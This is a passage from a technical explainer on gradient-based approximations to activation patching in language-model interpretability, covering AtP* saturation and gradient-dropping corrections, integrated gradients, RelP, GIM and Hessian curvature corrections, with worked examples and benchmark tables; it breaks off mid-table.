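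Huang and colleagues tested the same idea on a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They gave it lists of labeled entities and, in layer 21, replaced the keys for one record at a time with keys from a contrasting list. They predicted the resulting change in the logit difference using the exact change in attention and a gradient for everything after it. The predictions differed from the measured changes by 0.006 on average. For scale, replacing the keys and values together changed the logit difference by 0.080 on average.

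A larger experiment changed the positions encoded in the keys and again compared predictions with the results of running each edit. Over 92,160 edits, recomputing the attention weights exactly gave the right sign 95% to 97% of the time, against 73% to 75% for a prediction based on derivatives, and its average error was 74% to 83% lower. Some of this gain is unrelated to saturation, because the derivative-based prediction also approximated the rotation Qwen uses to encode position. Attribution patching doesn't have that problem, since it takes the replacement key directly from the contrasting run.

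### What the correction leaves out

Everything after the attention weights is still linearised. Suppose the head in the example sends its output to a later head that also gives one token a weight of 0.999, and that patching the first head's query would lower the later head's top score by 8. The correction gets the first head's weights right, but the gradient still passes through the later softmax, so the estimate for that route is again about 94 times too small. Estimates for values, head outputs and neurons that act mainly by changing a later head's attention have the same problem, and the correction doesn't change them.

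The position experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests how much this can matter. They compared their predictions with guessing that an edit would have no effect. Their predictions had 92% to 95% less error than that guess in layer 21 and 80% to 91% less in layer 14. When they included edits in layer 0, the overall reduction was only 36% to 51%. Most of the remaining error must therefore have come from layer 0, where the gradient approximates nearly the whole network. Zhang and Wang argue that curvature in the later network causes most of attribution patching's error in general, although they didn't include AtP\* in their comparison.

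The corrected estimates also can't be added as freely as the plain ones. If replacing a key cuts a token's weight from 0.999 to 0.251, then replacing the token's value as well has only about a quarter of the effect that the value's own estimate predicts, because that estimate assumes the clean weight. Huang and colleagues measured this by replacing keys and values together in the label task. Adding the separate estimates gave an average error of 0.082, slightly worse than predicting no effect. Including the interaction between the two cut the error to 0.004. This doesn't harm the ranking, since the screen treats keys and values as separate components, but a researcher who wants the effect of replacing both should measure it directly.

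Other remedies for saturation change the gradient. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path between the two activations, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes GIM, which uses a softer softmax in the backward pass.

### The same correction for MLP neurons

MLP neurons can saturate too. GELU, a common activation function, is nearly flat for strongly negative inputs and close to a straight line for large positive ones. If a neuron's input, called its pre-activation, is −4 on the clean prompt and 2 on the contrasting prompt, its activation rises from about 0 to 1.95. The slope at −4 is about −0.0005, so the gradient predicts a change of −0.003, which is about 650 times too small and has the wrong sign.

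Patching neurons after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues do, avoids this error. Zhang and Wang's results support that choice. Their correction for curvature reduced the error by 56% to 67% when neurons were patched before the activation function, but by only 2% to 7% when they were patched after it. They attribute the small gain to the nearly linear relationship that remains once the activation function is no longer involved.

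The same problem occurs when the researcher wants to know how an earlier component affects the output through a particular neuron. Kramár and colleagues propose a correction for this case that works like the one for attention. It estimates how the earlier component changes the neuron's pre-activation with a linear approximation, applies the activation function exactly, and multiplies the resulting change in activation by the metric's gradient with respect to that activation. In the example, if the earlier component raises the pre-activation from −4 to 2 and the gradient is 0.5, the corrected estimate is 0.98 instead of −0.0015.

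The MLP correction needs no additional multiplications for individual neurons. It takes much more compute when applied to a whole MLP layer as one component, because it must then compute the change in each neuron's pre-activation separately. Kramár and colleagues calculated how much compute the correction needs but did not test how much it improves the estimates.

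## Correcting the ranking where direct and indirect effects cancel

A component can affect the output directly, when what it adds to the residual stream reaches the final logits unchanged, and indirectly, when later layers take that addition as input and change their own outputs. If the two effects have opposite signs and nearly equal sizes, a small error in estimating either one can make an important component look negligible. Gradient dropping, the second correction in AtP\*, repeats the gradient estimate with a different layer blocked each time, which disrupts the cancellation.

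### Why later layers oppose earlier ones

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define the direct effect through an experiment. A researcher patches the component but keeps the output of every later layer at its clean value, so any change in the logits must have come straight along the residual stream. Ordinary activation patching lets the later layers respond, so it measures the total. On one prompt pair, the total is roughly the sum of the two parts:

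$$I(n) \approx I^{\text{direct}}(n) + I^{\text{indirect}}(n)$$

Only components at the last token position can have a direct effect, because anything from an earlier position has to pass through an attention head to reach the output.

Opposite signs are common because language models often compensate when one of their parts is disturbed, which is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. When they replaced a layer in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the logit that the leading answer had lost directly. A direct loss of 1.00 would therefore become a total loss of about 0.30. Some of the recovery came from later attention layers taking over, and the rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit and now lowered it less. Rushing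 and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models also compensate for single attention heads. The amount varied widely from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the head's whole direct effect.

A gradient can capture this opposition only if it is already present in the clean run. If a later layer reacted only to a large change, the backward pass would not include the reaction and the estimate would be too high, which verification would reveal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give evidence that much of the opposition is there from the start. In each of four models, they varied the signal in one or two neurons central to judging statements true or false, then measured the responses of 81 later components. The contributions of 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those worked against it. They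 had selected components that write truth-related words, so the proportion may be different elsewhere. But seven of the ten later heads they could test on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small also responded roughly in proportion, and all seven opposed the earlier signal.

Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Attribution patching uses only the slope at the clean activation, so errors of around 10% in the indirect part are plausible.

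### How cancellation magnifies an error

Suppose patching a component changes the metric by +1.00 directly and by −0.90 through later layers. The true total is 0.10. If the gradient gets the direct part right but overestimates the indirect part by 10%, it gives −0.99 for that part and 0.01 for the total. The estimate is ten times too small. When only the indirect part is wrong,

$$\text{relative error in the total} = \text{relative error in the indirect part} \times \frac{|I^{\text{indirect}}|}{|I|}$$

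The last factor is 9 here, so a 10% error in the indirect effect becomes a 90% error in the total. If the indirect effect were +0.90, the same 10% error would give a total of 1.99 instead of 1.90, which is only about 5% too large.

The screen severely underestimates a component only when the gradient's error falls in a fairly narrow range. If the gradient underestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is 0.19, which is harmless because it is too high. In this example, the estimate falls to a tenth of the true effect or less only when the gradient overestimates the indirect part by between 10% and about 12%. Few components will meet that condition, but with 2.9 million neurons to screen, there are many chances for it to occur.

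### Blocking one layer at a time

Kramár and colleagues run one backward pass for each of the model's $L$ layers. In pass $\ell$, they set to zero the gradient through everything that layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream, at every token position. This is equivalent to holding that layer's output at its clean value. The gradient can still travel past the layer along the residual stream, so the pass removes only the routes that go through it. With $\nabla f^{(\ell)}(a)$ as the resulting gradient, the estimate from that pass is

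$$\hat{I}_{\ell}(n) = (a' - a) \cdot \nabla f^{(\ell)}(a)$$

and the component's score is

$$\hat{c}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left|\hat{I}_{\ell}(n)\right|$$

Blocking the component's own layer removes the component's entire effect, so that term is always zero and the divisor is $L-1$. For queries and keys, the researcher computes the exact changes in attention weights once and multiplies them by the attention-weight gradients from each pass. With many prompt pairs, the final score is the average over pairs.

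In the example, let the model have 11 layers and let the whole indirect effect run through one of them.

| Blocked layer | Passes | Estimate in each pass | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component's own layer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The layer carrying the indirect effect | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Any other layer | 9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The sum is 1.09, and dividing by 10 gives a score of about 0.11, compared with a plain estimate of 0.01. The score is close to the true effect of 0.10 only by coincidence. In a 36-layer model, the same component would score only 0.038, because 34 passes would give 0.01 each and one would still give 1.00. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the true total would be zero, but the 11-layer score would still be 0.10. The score is therefore useful for deciding what to verify, but it is a poor estimate of the effect's size.

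A component whose effects don't cancel keeps the same or nearly the same score. If a component has only a direct effect of 0.50, ten of the 11 passes give 0.50 and its score is 0.50. If a component has a direct effect of 0.60 and an indirect effect of 0.40 through one layer, nine passes give 1.00 and one gives 0.60, for a score of 0.96. The loss is larger when the whole effect has to pass through several layers in turn, because blocking any of them reduces the estimate to zero. With three such layers, the score falls to 70% of the plain estimate in an 11-layer model and 91% in a 36-layer model.

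### Three requirements for the score

Kramár and colleagues want the score to meet three requirements. It shouldn't be much smaller than the plain estimate, because that would create new false negatives. It usually shouldn't be much larger either, because false positives use up the verification budget. But it should be much larger when cancellation has hidden an important component.

Their argument divides the gradient into paths. Each path is a set $s$ of later layers that the signal passes through, and it skips all the others along the residual stream. The empty set is the direct route. The plain estimate is the sum over all paths, and blocking a layer removes every path that includes it:

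$$\hat{I}(n) = \sum_{s} \hat{I}^{s}(n), \qquad \hat{I}_{\ell}(n) = \sum_{s\,:\,\ell \notin s} \hat{I}^{s}(n)$$

The argument is strongest for the first requirement. If only $k$ later layers matter to a component, blocking any layer other than those and its own leaves the estimate unchanged, so

$$\hat{c}(n) \geq \frac{L-1-k}{L-1}\,\left|\hat{I}(n)\right|$$

With 36 layers and $k = 5$, the score is at least 86% of the plain estimate, but with $k = 25$ that lower bound would fall to 29%. The evidence that $k$ is small is mixed. When McGrath and colleagues replaced an attention layer's output, few later attention layers changed much, but many later MLPs did.

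For the second requirement, the same reasoning shows that the score can be much larger than the plain estimate only if the paths cancel heavily. In the 36-layer example with $k = 5$, tripling the score would require the absolute sizes of the paths to add up to at least 15 times their net total. Kramár and colleagues think increases of more than about threefold are unlikely, but this is a judgement about typical networks. They don't measure the sizes of the paths, and five layers already allow 32 of them.

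The third requirement needs the extra assumption that every indirect path goes through just one later layer. The passes that block those layers then together undo the whole indirect effect, so the score is at least roughly the size of the direct effect divided by $L-1$, which is 0.10 in the 11-layer example. When paths go through several layers, their contributions can partly cancel even after one layer is blocked. Kramár and colleagues think this is unlikely to remove most of the benefit, but they don't rule it out.

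Gradient dropping fails when the opposing routes run through the same layer. Suppose one head in layer 7 carries +1.00 and another carries −0.99. Blocking layer 7 removes both, and blocking any other layer removes neither, so the score stays at about 0.01.

The same problem can arise within the component's own layer. In many transformers, the MLP reads the output of the attention heads in its layer, so it could cancel their direct effects, and no backward pass would separate the direct and indirect effects. Pythia computes attention and the MLP in parallel, so tests on it don't show how often this happens. In other models, a researcher could block the attention and MLP outputs separately, but this would take twice as many backward passes.

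### The cost in backward passes

Gradient dropping needs no additional forward passes, because every backward pass starts from the same clean run. It uses one backward pass for each of the model's $L$ layers. For Pythia-12B, that is 36 backward passes, which take about as much compute as 72 forward passes. Reusing intermediate results roughly halves this. Blocking a layer doesn't change the gradients in the layers after it, so each pass can start at the blocked layer with the gradients from an ordinary backward pass. The total, including the ordinary pass, is then equivalent to $(L+1)/2$ full backward passes, or 18.5 for Pythia-12B.

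An extra 72 forward passes of compute matters less the more candidates the researcher plans to verify. It adds about 7% to 1,000 verifications, but if 20 verifications would have been enough to find the components of interest, it raises the total from 24 passes to 96. AtP\* therefore compares poorly with the query-key correction alone in some of Kramár and colleagues' summary figures, which give as much weight to finding the first few components as to finding the next few hundred.

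### The neurons that gradient dropping rescued

Kramár and colleagues tested gradient dropping on neurons in Pythia-12B, using a prompt about which country Barcelona is in. They compared each neuron's true rank with its rank under plain attribution patching and under gradient dropping. Gradient dropping brought the neurons that plain attribution patching had most badly underranked much closer to their true ranks.

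To check whether cancellation was the cause, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. In the worked example this ratio is 1.00 / 0.10 = 10. The three most important rescued neurons had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with a direct effect. Among all neurons it was 0, because six of the prompt's seven positions have no direct route to the output.

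The first two ratios fit the explanation well. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, a ratio of 5.35 means later layers cancelled about 81% of the direct effect, and a ratio of 12.2 means they cancelled about 92%.

Cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain the ratio of 0, because a neuron with no direct effect has nothing for an indirect effect to cancel. Most likely, two indirect routes opposed each other, for example through different attention heads that read the neuron's position. Gradient dropping can expose this as well. Suppose the estimates are +1.00 through one layer and −0.99 through another, so the plain estimate is 0.01. In an 11-layer model, blocking the first of these layers gives 0.99 in absolute value, blocking the second gives 1.00, and eight other passes give 0.01 each. The score is 2.07 / 10, or about 0.21.

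So the method may work more widely than the direct-against-indirect account implies, but the ratio can't confirm that this happened with the third neuron. The argument for the third requirement doesn't cover this neuron either, because it assumes a large direct effect. A researcher could check by patching the neuron again while holding one later layer at a time at its clean output, which takes at most 35 runs in Pythia-12B. If two routes cancel, the measured effect should jump when one of the layers responsible is held fixed.

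Few later studies have tested gradient dropping. For example, the attribution-patching baseline in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) includes neither AtP\* correction.

### Why many prompts reduce the benefit

Direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel on one prompt pair often don't on the next. Kramár and colleagues found that, for this reason, gradient dropping helped less when they averaged over many pairs. This is unsurprising given the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda measured.

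Suppose a component has a direct effect of +1.00 on each of four prompt pairs, and indirect effects of −0.90, −0.40, −1.20 and −0.60. If the gradient overestimates the size of every indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total effects are 0.01, 0.56, −0.32 and 0.34. A ranking based only on the first pair would miss the component, but the average absolute estimate across all four is 0.31. The signed average of the true effects is 0.225, so the plain ranking already places the component high enough.

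Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend plain attribution patching for neurons when there are many prompt pairs. Gradient dropping is easiest to justify when the researcher has one prompt pair and many components, and can run hundreds of verifications.

### A comparison on Gemma-2-9B

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared the AtP\* ranking with the plain one in a wider study of how to use a limited number of exact measurements. They screened the 14,336 neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B, with 30 groups of prompts for each of three tasks. They used AtP\* to choose 256 neurons in a layer, measured those exactly and kept the plain estimates for the rest. A layer's error is the sum of its neurons' absolute errors divided by the sum of their absolute true effects.

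| Task | Error, plain ranking | Error, AtP\* ranking | Seconds per layer, plain | Seconds per layer, AtP\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 1.292% | 1.286% | 2.61 | 3.46 |
| Factual completion | 1.725% | 1.721% | 1.29 | 2.69 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.909% | 0.898% | 1.67 | 2.62 |

AtP\* barely reduced the error and took 33% to 109% longer. At the speed of exhaustive patching in the same test, the extra time would have been enough for roughly 100 more exact measurements per layer on the first task, 375 on the second and 200 on the third. Even the small gains may partly reflect unequal numbers of measurements, because the plain ranking got only as many as fitted within the running time of another method in the study. On subject-verb agreement, this was probably slightly fewer than 256.

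This is good evidence against spending extra compute on gradient dropping to get accurate effects for a whole layer. It is much weaker evidence about rare misses, because a single neuron hardly affects the average. If a neuron accounted for 0.5% of all the effects in its layer, about 70 times the average neuron's share, the plain estimate of its effect could be 90% too small. Correcting that estimate with AtP\* in one of the 90 combinations of prompt group and layer would reduce the average error by only about 0.005 percentage points. The measured improvement on indirect object identification was 0.006 points, which is compatible with AtP\* having corrected one such neuron or none.

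There was also little room to improve on the plain ranking for the largest effects, because in the study's main experiments that ranking, followed by verification, already found nearly all of the ten largest in each layer. Counting how many of the largest 100 or 1,000 effects each ranking recovered would be a better test of gradient dropping.

Until someone runs one, a researcher working with a single prompt pair could verify most candidates in the order of the plain ranking, with the query-key correction for attention components, and reserve perhaps a tenth of the budget for the candidates that gradient dropping moves up the most. The researcher could also store the estimate from each pass, because if one is much larger than the rest, the layer blocked in that pass is probably the one that opposes the component.

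## Choosing among other corrections to the gradient estimate

AtP\* repairs two specific faults in attribution patching. Other methods change the estimate more broadly, by averaging the gradient over several points, altering the rules of the backward pass or adding a term for curvature. When the estimates are used only to choose candidates for verification, a correction should save at least as much compute in verification as it uses. For example, a correction that takes as long as 30 forward passes should move important components far enough up the ranking to save at least 30 verifications.

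### Averaging the gradient along a path

The plain estimate fails when the slope at the clean activation differs from the slopes on the way to the replacement. Integrated gradients samples the slope at $S$ points along the straight line between the two activations and averages the results:

$$\hat{I}^{\text{IG}}(n) = \delta \cdot \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} \nabla f\!\left(a + \tfrac{j - 1/2}{S}\,\delta\right)$$

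With enough points, integrated gradients gives the exact effect, because the slopes along a path add up to the total change. In the earlier example with the metric $4\sigma(a_1+a_2)$, the summed input falls from 6 to 0 and the true effect is −1.99. The plain estimate was −0.06, while integrated gradients with five points gives −1.99.

This version moves one component while all the others keep their clean values, so each component needs its own $S$ forward and backward passes. An exact patch takes only one forward pass, so this version is too slow to use as a screen. Zhang and Wang estimate that using ten points per head on the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 GPU-days per task, which they call infeasible. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, patching the same heads exactly would take about a thirtieth as long, or 20 GPU-hours.

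The faster version moves all the activations together, or blends the two prompts' input embeddings, and takes $S$ forward and backward passes in total. Ten points take about as much compute as 30 forward passes. But this version estimates each component's share of the joint effect, not the effect of patching it alone. Suppose patching moves two components from 0 to 1, and the metric changes by $t_1 + t_2 + 0.1t_1^2 + 2t_1t_2$. Patching the first component alone changes the metric by 1.1, and the plain gradient estimate is 1.0. When both components move together, integrated gradients scores the first at 2.1 and the second at 2.0. These scores add up to 4.1, the effect of patching both, so the method divides the joint effect correctly. But they predict the effect of patching each component alone, which is what verification will measure, less accurately than the plain gradient does.

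Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, bend the path. For one connection between components, they found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight line, and they argue that averaging over these flat stretches makes the score unreliable. Their path instead follows the direction that brings the model's output closest to its output with the replacement activation:

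$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{u_j}{\|u_j\|}, \qquad u_j = \nabla_{\gamma}\,\big\|G(\gamma_j) - G(a')\big\|^2$$

Here $G$ is the model's output as a function of the activation, and the path starts at $\gamma_0 = a$. The score is $\delta$ times the average gradient of the metric along this path. Each step takes one forward pass and two backward passes, one to choose the direction and one to compute the score.

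The argument for bending the path is weak when the goal is to predict the effect of a single patch, because the metric doesn't change on a flat stretch and ordinary integrated gradients correctly counts no change there. EAP-GP, unlike integrated gradients, doesn't guarantee a correct total, because it takes gradients along a curved path but multiplies them by the straight-line change. For example, if the metric is $x^2y$ and the path runs from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (1, 1), the true change is 1 but this calculation gives 1.17. Every step also has length one, so the update rule doesn't ensure that the path ends at the replacement. The main evidence for EAP-GP comes from circuits in GPT-2 models, where it improved faithfulness by up to 17.7%.

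### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the form of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$:

$$\hat{I}^{\text{RelP}}(n) = (a' - a) \cdot \rho(n)$$

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, take $\rho$ from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes a score backward through a network by fixed rules. A programmer can implement the rules by treating certain quantities as constants in an ordinary backward pass:

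- In layer normalisation, the number the model divides by is constant.
- GELU multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, and this factor is constant.
- Where a gated MLP multiplies two activations together, each receives half the gradient.

Linear layers and attention kept their ordinary gradients in the experiments. RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

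RelP's rule for GELU uses the slope of the line from the origin to the current point instead of the slope at that point, so it is exact when the replacement pre-activation is zero. If a neuron's pre-activation falls from 2 to 0, its activation falls by 1.95, which RelP predicts correctly, while the gradient predicts 2.17. The rule doesn't fix the estimate for a saturated neuron. In the earlier case of a rise from −4 to 2, RelP predicts an increase of 0.0002, but the true increase is 1.95.

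Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 indirect-object prompt pairs, using logit difference as the metric. The table gives each estimate's Pearson correlation with the exact effects from activation patching, with attribution patching listed first.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
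| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

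RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and needed no extra compute. But its largest gains were on the residual stream and MLP outputs, which a researcher usually has enough compute to measure exactly. The gains on attention outputs were mostly small, and the correlations for the largest model, Qwen2-7B, stayed between 0.55 and 0.62. A few very large effects can also dominate a Pearson correlation, so a researcher can't infer from a value of 0.95 how many of the top 100 components a ranking would find. These comparisons didn't test RelP on single neurons, queries or keys.

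The experiment changed the normalisation and activation rules together, so it can't show which one helped. Baroni and colleagues found that removing layer normalisation barely improved residual-stream estimates, which suggests that much of the gain came from the activation rule.

The choice between these methods changes the ranking a great deal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) scored attention heads and whole MLP blocks in five models with both RelP and the all-at-once form of integrated gradients. The average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.36. When each method was used to list the important components for each task, the overlap between the lists (shared members divided by all members) was 0.23. Two equally long lists with that overlap have about 37% of their members in common. The paper didn't rank the components by exact patching, so we can't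 tell from this comparison which method was right. In the two Gemma models, the lists from integrated gradients were 94% and 99% MLP blocks, which is another reason to rank attention components and MLPs separately.

GIM, short for Gradient Interaction Modifications, also changes the backward pass. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, designed it for a problem they call attention self-repair. With the earlier notation, the gradient of the metric with respect to one attention score is

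$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j} = p_j \sum_{k} p_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information and almost ignores a third. Lowering either score moves attention to the other token, so the output barely changes and the gradient is close to zero. Lowering both would move attention to the third token and change the output. Edin and colleagues found between 65 and 1,200 such cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset.

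GIM divides the scores by a temperature of 2 before it computes the softmax gradient. If the three scores are 0, 0 and −8, this raises the third token's weight in the backward pass from 0.0002 to 0.009, so the gradient no longer vanishes. GIM also freezes layer normalisation and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations. It takes about as much compute as attribution patching.

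For the two redundant tokens, the plain gradient correctly estimated the effect of patching one, and GIM overestimates it. GIM helps with ordinary saturation because its softer softmax makes the slope at a weight of 0.999 at least 15 times steeper. But it steepens the slope even when the replacement changes the score too little to matter, whereas the query-key correction calculates exactly whether the change is large enough. In Zhang and Wang's tests on single heads, GIM had larger errors than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On factual completion in Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching's top five heads included 46% of the five most important ones, and GIM's included 24%. GIM remains useful for finding redundant components that noising one at a time can't detect, and its circuits scored well in Edin and colleagues' tests.

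### Adding the curvature term

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by calculating the largest part of what it leaves out. The error consists of the Hessian term from the earlier Taylor expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, and a remainder $\Phi$, which can grow no faster than the cube of the change:

$$|\Phi| \leq \tfrac{L_3}{6}\,\|\delta\|^3$$

The constant $L_3$ bounds how quickly the Hessian can change along the path. Halving the activation change divides the Hessian term by 4 and the bound on the remainder by 8, so for small activation changes the Hessian term accounts for nearly all the error. Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$ from three points on each path. The resulting bound held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, so it is only a rough guide.

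The Hessian is too large to compute in full, but the correction needs only its product with $\delta$. The program computes the gradient, multiplies it by $\delta$ to get a single number, and differentiates that number again. This gives $H\delta$, called a Hessian-vector product. The one-step correction adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$ to the plain estimate. The multi-step version divides the path into $K$ parts and repeats the correction at the start of each:

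$$\hat{I}_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left[\frac{1}{K}\,\delta \cdot \nabla f(a_k) + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top} H(a_k)\,\delta\right], \qquad a_k = a + \tfrac{k}{K}\,\delta$$

With $K$ steps, the limit on the remainder falls by a factor of $K^2$. Zhang and Wang also divide the Hessian term by the plain estimate to get a reliability score, which is higher for less reliable estimates:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{I}(n)|}$$

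The sigmoid metric shows how these formulas behave when the change is large. In each row of the table, the summed input moves between two values.

| Input | Plain estimate | Score | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, five points | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 0 | −0.06 | 3.0 | −0.24 | −1.95 | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| 0 to 6 | +6.00 | 0 | +6.00 | +2.03 | +1.99 | +1.99 |
| −2 to 6 | +3.36 | 3.0 | +13.60 | +3.63 | +3.55 | +3.51 |

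In the first row, one step recovers only a little of the missing effect. In the second, the curvature at the starting point is zero, so the score is also zero, even though the estimate is three times too large. In the third, the plain estimate is nearly right, and the one-step correction makes it much worse. Five steps work well in every row.

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table shows six of their fourteen combinations of model and task.

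| Model and task | Plain estimate | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
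| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not run |

On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error, as it did in the third row of the sigmoid table. The changes in activation were too large for a single quadratic approximation, and Zhang and Wang recommend at least three steps in such cases. On the other models, one step reduced the error, but less for the most important heads than for typical ones. The median error across all heads and prompts fell by 72% to 90%, for example from 7.4% to 0.8% in Gemma-2-2B. Typical heads change less between the prompts, and errors on them matter least in a screen.

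On factual completion, five-step correction and integrated gradients both have large errors, even though both should approach the exact effect of patching one head. On Gemma-2-2B they agree with each other to within 0.1 percentage points, but both differ from the measured effects by about 41%. On Pythia-410M, their errors were 64.4% and 63.9%. Since the two methods agree with each other but not with the measurement, the most likely explanation is that they approximate a different quantity from the one the experiment measured, for example because of a difference in averaging.

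There is stronger evidence that most of the error comes from the later network. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the whole network, as seen from one neuron, with the curvature of that neuron's own activation function. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

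In GPT-2 Small, the one-step correction moved L4H11 (layer 4, head 11), a head that detects repeated tokens, closer to its true rank. On 50 indirect-object prompts, the head's true effect was 0.765, the 7th largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, and the reliability score of 1.32 flagged the head as suspect. A researcher verifying heads in rank order would have reached L4H11 after 12 measurements instead of 27. Across all 144 heads, however, the correction barely changed the rank correlation with the true effects, which was 0.567 with the correction and 0.568 without it.

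### What the reliability score costs

Zhang and Wang propose screening every component with attribution patching, flagging those with high reliability scores and correcting only the flagged ones. They tested how well the score identifies estimates that are wrong by more than 50%, using 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. At a threshold of 0.3, it flagged about 1,440 components (40%), of which about 520 had estimates that were this wrong (a precision of 36%). It caught 89% of all such estimates (the recall) and missed about 65.

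The threshold doesn't carry over well between experiments. In another test on Pythia-410M, 0.3 flagged only 7% of components, and correcting them reduced the median error by 10%. The score also has the wrong denominator for a screen. A component with an estimate of 0.001 and a score of 1 might have a true effect of 0.002, which is too small to need verifying. Ranking components by the absolute value of the corrected estimate would make better use of the same calculation.

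The more serious problem is that applying the correction selectively saves no computation. The reliability score contains $\delta^{\top}H\delta$, so a researcher who has computed the score already has the one-step correction. Zhang and Wang report that selective correction captures 97% of the gain with 28% of the computation, but this seems to leave out the computation needed to choose which components to correct. Their timings for connections in GPT-2 seem to have the same omission. The plain estimates took 1.6 seconds and the full correction took 5.8. They estimate about 1.9 seconds for selective correction with 7% of connections flagged, which is the original 1.6 seconds plus 7% of the extra 4.2. If the scores come from Hessian-vector products for every connection, the total can't be much less than 5.8 seconds.

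The score could still save compute as a way to choose components for the five-step correction, or for exact patching.

### When a correction takes longer than an exact patch

A Hessian-vector product for one component requires a forward pass and two backward passes, while patching the component exactly requires only one forward pass, so correcting components one at a time is hard to justify. Zhang and Wang instead compute all the corrections together. They take one product for the combined change in every component and read off each component's share from the result. On Pythia-410M this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for attribution patching.

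The joint calculation has the same weakness as all-at-once integrated gradients. For component $i$, it gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^{\top} H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} \delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

Only the first term belongs in the estimate for patching $i$ alone. The rest comes from interactions with components that this patch leaves unchanged. In the earlier two-component example, the joint correction for the first component gives 2.1, but the true effect is 1.1.

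Zhang and colleagues (including Wang) measured the size of these interactions in Qwen3-8B. With 32 heads, the median ratio of the combined interaction terms (the square root of their summed squares) to a head's own curvature term was 5.8. With all 1,152 heads, it was 77. A joint correction for so many heads could easily consist mostly of interactions, so Zhang and Wang's accuracy results probably rest on corrections computed one component at a time. Their main measure of compute, backward passes per head, is consistent with this, as is the appendix on circuits, which specifies isolated corrections. If so, the fast timings for joint corrections don't apply to the accurate results.

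In the October 2026 timings of isolated corrections on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took 0.13 seconds and one exact check took 0.009 seconds, a ratio of about 15. Part of the gap arose because the program ran the exact checks in batches of 16 but the products one at a time. At that ratio, saving 15 exact checks, as for L4H11, would offset the time for one product per prompt but not for one per head.

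Zhang and colleagues also tested these corrections in the Gemma-2-9B comparison that included AtP\*, again on 256 neurons per layer. These are their results for indirect object identification, with error and time averaged over layers.

| Method | Error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
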